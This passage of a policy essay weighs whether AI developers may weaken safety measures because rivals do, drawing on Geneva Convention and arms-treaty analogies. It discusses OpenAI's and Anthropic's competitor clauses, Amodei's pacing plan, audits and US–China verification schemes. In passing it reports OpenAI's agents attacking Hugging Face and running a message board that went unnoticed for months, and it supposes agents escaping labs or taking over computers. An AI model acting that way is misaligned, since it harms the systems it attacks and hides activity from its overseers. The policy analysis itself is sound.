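In most discussions of supreme emergency, the victims belong to the country that poses the threat. Benbaji's *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* describes the philosopher Daniel Statman's argument that when a community's existence is at stake and it is "us" or "them", most people would justify choosing "us". Perhaps America may put its own citizens before China's in this way, but Brazilians are not "them". They threaten nobody, have no vote in either country, and could also be killed by an AI disaster.

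Supporters of the matching argument reply that Brazilians would also have to live with a Chinese victory. In the worked example, matching the rival's carelessness makes a safe victory by the rival 21 percentage points less likely and a disaster five points more likely. A Brazilian who does not mind who wins gets nothing in return for the extra risk. One who would prefer us to win gains if the rival's victory, compared with ours, would be at least 24% as bad as a disaster (5 ÷ 21). Someone who expects a Chinese victory to bring permanent dictatorship might well accept that exchange, but someone who expects to buy cheap software from whichever country wins would not.

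The reply can succeed, then, but whether it does depends on what people in other countries fear, which Washington can't decide for them. Churchill faced the same difficulty in the winter of 1939–40, when he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to stop German ships carrying iron ore. He told the cabinet that small nations "must not tie our hands when we are fighting for their rights". Norway's government refused consent. Walzer thought Churchill was right about the Nazis but had no right to accept the risk on the Norwegians' behalf, especially before Britain was close to defeat. Britain laid the mines anyway on 8 April 1940. Germany, whose invasion fleet was already at sea, attacked Norway the next day. Churchill was right that neutrality would not protect the Norwegians, but they still had reason to resent his choosing for them.

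International law gives bystanders some support. In 1941 a tribunal ruled that Canada was responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms in Washington State. It held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. Canada could not have defended itself by pointing to a dirtier smelter elsewhere.

### Duties that hold whatever the enemy does

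Many duties in the law of war work the same way. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require humane treatment of people who take no part in the fighting "in all circumstances". An army may not torture prisoners even if its enemy does. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers it a rule of customary law that the duty to respect the law of war does not depend on reciprocity (Henckaerts, 2005, *Study on customary international humanitarian law*).

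The law of war still permits a few reprisals, which are otherwise illegal acts that a state uses to make its enemy obey the law again. They must be proportionate and must stop when the enemy complies. Skipping a safety test wouldn't qualify even by analogy, because it puts no pressure on China to test its own systems.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is the closest thing to a safety test in the laws of war. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. For an AI weapon, reviewers would have to ask, among other things, whether it can tell soldiers from civilians. The duty still applies even if an enemy skips its own reviews.

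More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including China, Russia, Britain and France. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and India, Israel and Pakistan are also outside it. The treaty therefore requires China, but not the United States, to review its weapons, though the Pentagon has required legal reviews under its own policy since 1974. Lawyers disagree about whether customary international law requires states outside the treaty to conduct these reviews.

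Article 36 is a modest safeguard. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how carefully China does it. Reviewers check whether a weapon is lawful, which covers only part of its reliability. The duty covers means of warfare, so it doesn't apply to a commercial model that might escape from a laboratory.

### Duties that depend on the other side

Arms treaties often let a country respond in kind to a rival's conduct. When countries banned the use of poison gas in war in 1925, many reserved the right to use it against an enemy that used it first. Under a naval treaty of 1936, America, Britain and France could build larger battleships if a country outside the treaty did so. They raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons in 1938, after Japan refused to say what it was building. In 2019 America left a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles,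 saying that Russia had broken it. American officials also complained that China had never been bound by it.

Whether a rival's breach releases a country from a duty depends mainly on whom the duty protects. Prisoners and civilians don't lose their claim to protection because their government, or someone else's, behaves badly. A limit on battleships protects each navy from the other, so a country that keeps to it alone no longer gets the protection it was promised. Some duties that once depended on a rival's compliance no longer do. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, forbids its members to use chemical weapons under any circumstances, even in retaliation, and backs the ban with inspections.

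A rival's conduct can justify dropping some AI safety measures but not others. A test that stops an agent from shutting down hospitals protects patients, and China's failure to run one does not release an American laboratory from its duty to them. An agreed limit on the computing power used for training is more like a treaty limit on battleships. If China broke it, America would have good grounds to exceed it too, but would still owe its own citizens and everyone else whatever tests the larger models required.

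## What a careful side can do about a careless rival

A developer whose rival skips safety tests has options besides skipping its own or stopping work. It can keep its safeguards slightly stronger than the rival's, slow down only as much as its lead allows, ask governments to set binding rules for all developers, or make a limited agreement with the rival.

### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI has written the first of these options into company policy. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could kill or severely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability: making biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. In April 2025 the company added a clause that allows it to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in one of these areas if another developer releases a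 system with dangerous abilities in that area and without comparable safeguards.

Under its own conditions, the company may lower its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announces it publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

OpenAI's reason is a version of premise 2. Once a rival's model will help anyone who asks, refusals by OpenAI's model prevent less harm. Critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2025). Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the race to the bottom was speeding up.

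Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a rival releases a similar model at 2. The last condition lets OpenAI drop to just above 2. A third company with the same clause could also drop that far, but neither could use the other's move to go lower. The clause stops the race before the bottom, but that may still be close to the level of the most careless company.

The clause's effect depends mostly on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. For misuse, it could often honestly conclude that it had, since a terrorist needs help from only one model. It is hard to see how it could for automated AI research, because a rival losing control of its system does not make OpenAI's any safer. Yet the clause covers all three areas. Several companies might also each conclude that their own small reduction made no difference,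 like Glover's bandits taking one bean from every plate.

The clause may change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, says the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

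Anthropic used to promise to pause training if its models outgrew its safeguards, but it dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to bind itself alone while competitors were advancing rapidly. The company also argued that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace. It still promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. In November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and cited the February decision among its reasons.

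A pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because a company is then most tempted to carry on. Anthropic now promises a delay only when it is ahead and a delay would hurt it least. In its defence, a pledge that a company would break under pressure protects nobody and misleads regulators who rely on it.

A company could also write a clause in the opposite direction, promising to adopt a stricter measure as soon as named rivals do. In a stag hunt, the company gives up nothing by making this promise if the rivals refuse, and the promise gives each of them a reason to accept. Hassabis and Amodei came close to this when they said they would support a pause that everyone joined. But "a pause" is too vague to hold anyone to. A usable clause would have to specify the measure, the rivals and the evidence needed to show compliance.

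### Spending part of a lead

Amodei's pacing proposal of September 2026 has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its offices and systems, much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

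Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of that time. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet. He argued that today's models give safety researchers plenty to study, so a month of delay is more useful than it used to be.

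In November Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He wants states to be free to set stricter rules, and companies that obey the law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz quotes and endorses him on both points.

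Amodei accepts much of the matching argument. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the objection that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". He still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", and Kumari reports that he regards a Chinese project pulling ahead as a significant risk to national security. His position implies that American companies should slow down only as far as their lead permits.

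Suppose America is seven months ahead and is willing to let its lead shrink to three months. If American developers work at three quarters of their usual speed and Chinese developers do not slow down, the lead shrinks by a quarter of a month every month and takes 16 months to fall to three. American developers make 12 months' worth of progress in that time, so safety researchers gain four months. At half speed, the lead would fall to three months in eight months, and safety researchers would again gain four.

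Chinese developers might slow down too, because they rely partly on copying American ones. Let *L* be the lead, *R* the reserve, and *k* the share of the American slowdown that carries over to China. The time gained is

(*L* − *R*) / (1 − *k*).

| Starting lead, with 3 months kept in reserve | China does not slow | China slows half as much | China slows two thirds as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4 months gained | 8 months | 12 months |
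| 13 months | 10 months gained | 20 months | 30 months |

Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two by slowing down. With a seven-month American lead, he gets one year only if Chinese developers slow down two thirds as much as American ones, and two years only if they slow down five sixths as much. So he also wants tighter chip controls and measures against smuggling, distillation and theft, which he thinks could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. That is rather slow, given that he is worried about the next 6 to 12 months.

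These measures also work partly against one another. If American companies stop Chinese ones from copying them, *L* rises but *k* falls. A 13-month lead over a rival that learns nothing from America gives 10 months for safety, while a seven-month lead over a rival that slows down three quarters as much gives 16. A government that wanted only time for safety might prefer a rival that followed closely, but this would be risky, because a close follower has less catching up to do if it finds its own method.

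In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America should measure its lead in computing power instead of months. America has about nine times as much computing power as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which could make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that rate, a laboratory that had given up four months of its lead could regain them in about four and a half months. If the two countries' models were equally good, America could still run about nine times as many of them, including those that defend its networks.

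The best answer to the fear that a lead, once given up, is gone is that faster American research could win it back. But the gap between American and Chinese models has not widened steadily since 2023, as it should have if American research were that much faster. The likely reason is copying. Parrack similarly argues that a lead spies can steal overnight is an illusion, and wants America to use some of the time it gains to secure its laboratories. Winning back a lead would also mean racing later, with more dangerous systems.

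Tighter chip controls have drawbacks. China can respond by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and American data centers use many Chinese components, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* raises a deeper objection, based on Roussel and colleagues' model of a frontrunner that pauses while the laggard sprints. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing. If the model is right, his priorities are backwards. But it is only a model, and a laggard with too few chips may be unable to sprint even if it has little fear of a catastrophe.

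### Who should hold the brake

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei within days, and that Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI too. The New Indian Express points out that none of them named a speed, so their support required nothing of them. It also reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company had stopped a proposal for an industry self-regulator by phoning Trump, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories.

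When Trump refused to slow down, Altman replied that the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Trump and Amodei both want to stop China from catching up, and Amodei urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", so they disagree less about China than this exchange suggests.

That phrase helps explain the Chinese response. Alberto quotes the Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A Chinese official who feared AI as much as Amodei does could still object to a plan under which China would have to accept permanent second place before anyone consults it.

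In America, the strongest objections have been about who would enforce the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is sincere and right about the race to the bottom, but doubts that an industry can police itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers they work beside will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books until Enron collapsed in 2001.

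The evaluators' connections also invite suspicion. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* notes that METR receives some from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Dario Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years according to the same article. These ties don't show that anyone's findings are false. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was critical, but it was about Anthropic's main competitor.

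An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how to make auditors more independent. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. For two years, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories. A common fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories polluted less. The method would carry over only partly to AI, because remeasuring smoke is much easier than measuring whether a model is deceptive. But AI companies could pay into a common fund and let somebody else assign their evaluators, which would barely slow them down.

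Karpf objects mainly to voluntary oversight, but Amodei wants to go further. In the September essay he called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing. Karpf answers that Amodei favours only rules that would help Anthropic, such as requiring everyone else to adopt tests it already carries out. Karpf may be right about Amodei's motives, but that is a weak reason to reject a particular test, since the laboratory that adopted a good test first will always gain when its competitors have to follow.

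The second step of Amodei's plan also runs into competition law. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on limiting what they produce, and an agreement among laboratories to develop models more slowly looks a lot like that. Good intentions are no defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, although the society said that low bids led to unsafe structures. Companies would therefore need help from the government to agree on a speed. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

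They have reason to be wary, because laboratories that may legally discuss how fast to release models could easily move on to what to charge for them. A statute that set the limit would avoid this danger, since the companies would not need to agree on anything. Sacks suggests instead that the companies simply agree among themselves not to build superintelligence, which would leave them to make the deal without a regulator present.

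### The White House Accord

Trump rejected pacing but accepted audits. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. On December 3 the White House said the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards the auditors will apply.

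The accord's advantage over a promise by one company is that when all six companies pay for auditors, none falls behind the others. Its main weakness is that it sets no penalties. Earlier promises of this kind have had mixed results. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on testing, security and other matters. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored what the companies had publicly disclosed about keeping them. The average score was just over 50% overall and 17% on protecting model weights. Companies may do more than they disclose, especially about security, but the public cannot rely on measures that companies keep private.

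Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory can still choose its speed and gains as much as before from going faster. In Gan's model, even a binding rule that made every laboratory spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research would lower the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common limit on pace would lower it to about 4%. These percentages come from one pessimistic scenario. A fall of 21 points would still be well worth having, so Gan's argument shows that audits would leave most of the risk, not that they are useless.

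Audits and speed limits are also harder to separate in practice than in the model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it failed the company's own safety standard. If outside auditors could do the same to any laboratory's model, a developer that raced ahead of its safety work would gain nothing by finishing early. The accord could slow developers in this way if the standards due in January included rules for what happens to a model that fails. Without such rules, an auditor can only write a critical report.

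An explicit speed limit requires something measurable. In late November OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. It suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is a single number that is hard to argue about, but it depends on the text, and training by trial and reward can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all. A regulator could instead limit the computing power used for research, which is easier to count, though developers could then try to get more out of each chip.

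### Agreements that need little trust

None of this binds a Chinese laboratory. Amodei proposes a ladder of agreements with China. The lowest rung is a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Above it are shared tests for acute dangers and a global standards body, then a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and at the top a broad slowdown or pause. His condition for every rung, as Kumari reports it, is sensible. Either each side must be able to verify that the other complies, or the agreement must be so limited that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage.

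Sharing safety methods meets this condition best, because a country that helps a rival keep its AI under control benefits even if it gets nothing back. In December 1962, for example, the Pentagon official John McNaughton publicly described the coded locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authority, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would install them too. But some safety methods also reveal or improve capabilities, which makes them risky to share. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, fearing that the details would reveal too much about American warheads. The problem is worse in AI, where the method that made GPT-3 follow instructions also made it a far better product. Tests for dangerous behaviour and descriptions of past accidents are safer to share than training methods.

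A hotline to the rival is almost as cheap. Suppose an agent escapes from an American laboratory and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. The Chinese government might mistake this for an attack by the American government, and a prompt call from Washington could keep it from striking back. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship in June 1967, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviets that the American aircraft heading there were going to help the ship.

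A call to a rival government helps only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The caller also has to know that something has gone wrong, and OpenAI took months to discover its agents' message board. If developers miss their own accidents or keep quiet about them, their governments will have little to report to each other.

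Limits on development need verification, which is much harder. The New Indian Express compares two arms treaties. In 1963 America, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they could not reliably detect them. In 1972 America and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. Amodei uses the missile talks as a model for a limit on AI self-improvement. But a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

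Inspectors would therefore have to look inside, or the chips would have to keep records. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a method in which, roughly, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training. Inspectors later choose two fingerprints, ask the developer for the data and code used between them, and repeat that short stretch of training. If the result does not match the second fingerprint, the developer has lied about what the chip was doing. Inspectors can check a small random sample instead of the whole run. The method has two large gaps. Developers would have to show somebody their most valuable secrets, and inspectors could not check chips they do not know exist. The second gap is serious if, as Epoch AI estimates, smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power.

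Verification can be imperfect as long as it catches cheating quickly compared with the size of the lead. Suppose America and China agree to work at half speed and China secretly returns to full speed. China gains half a month on America every month, so if inspectors take four months to notice, America loses two months of its lead. If it started seven months ahead, it would still lead by five. China is already behind and would fall further behind if America cheated, so it has reason to demand better verification than America needs, and American negotiators should expect it to.

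Official talks have barely reached the easiest kinds of agreement. American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which required neither side to give up anything it wanted. When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, told NDTV that leaders on both sides have to weigh AI against every other dispute between them, from rare earths to the war in Iran.

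Verification technology can improve before politics does. Fist and Khan report that the AI company employees who signed July's open letter on pacing asked the government to support an international effort to develop verification tools. Similar work has opened the way to treaties before. In 1976 governments set up a group of experts in Geneva to work out how to detect underground nuclear tests from the tremors they cause. Seismologists from both sides of the Cold War took part, and in 1996 countries began to sign a ban on all nuclear tests, though it has never entered into force. No one in the AI industry expects to have anything close to those 20 years.
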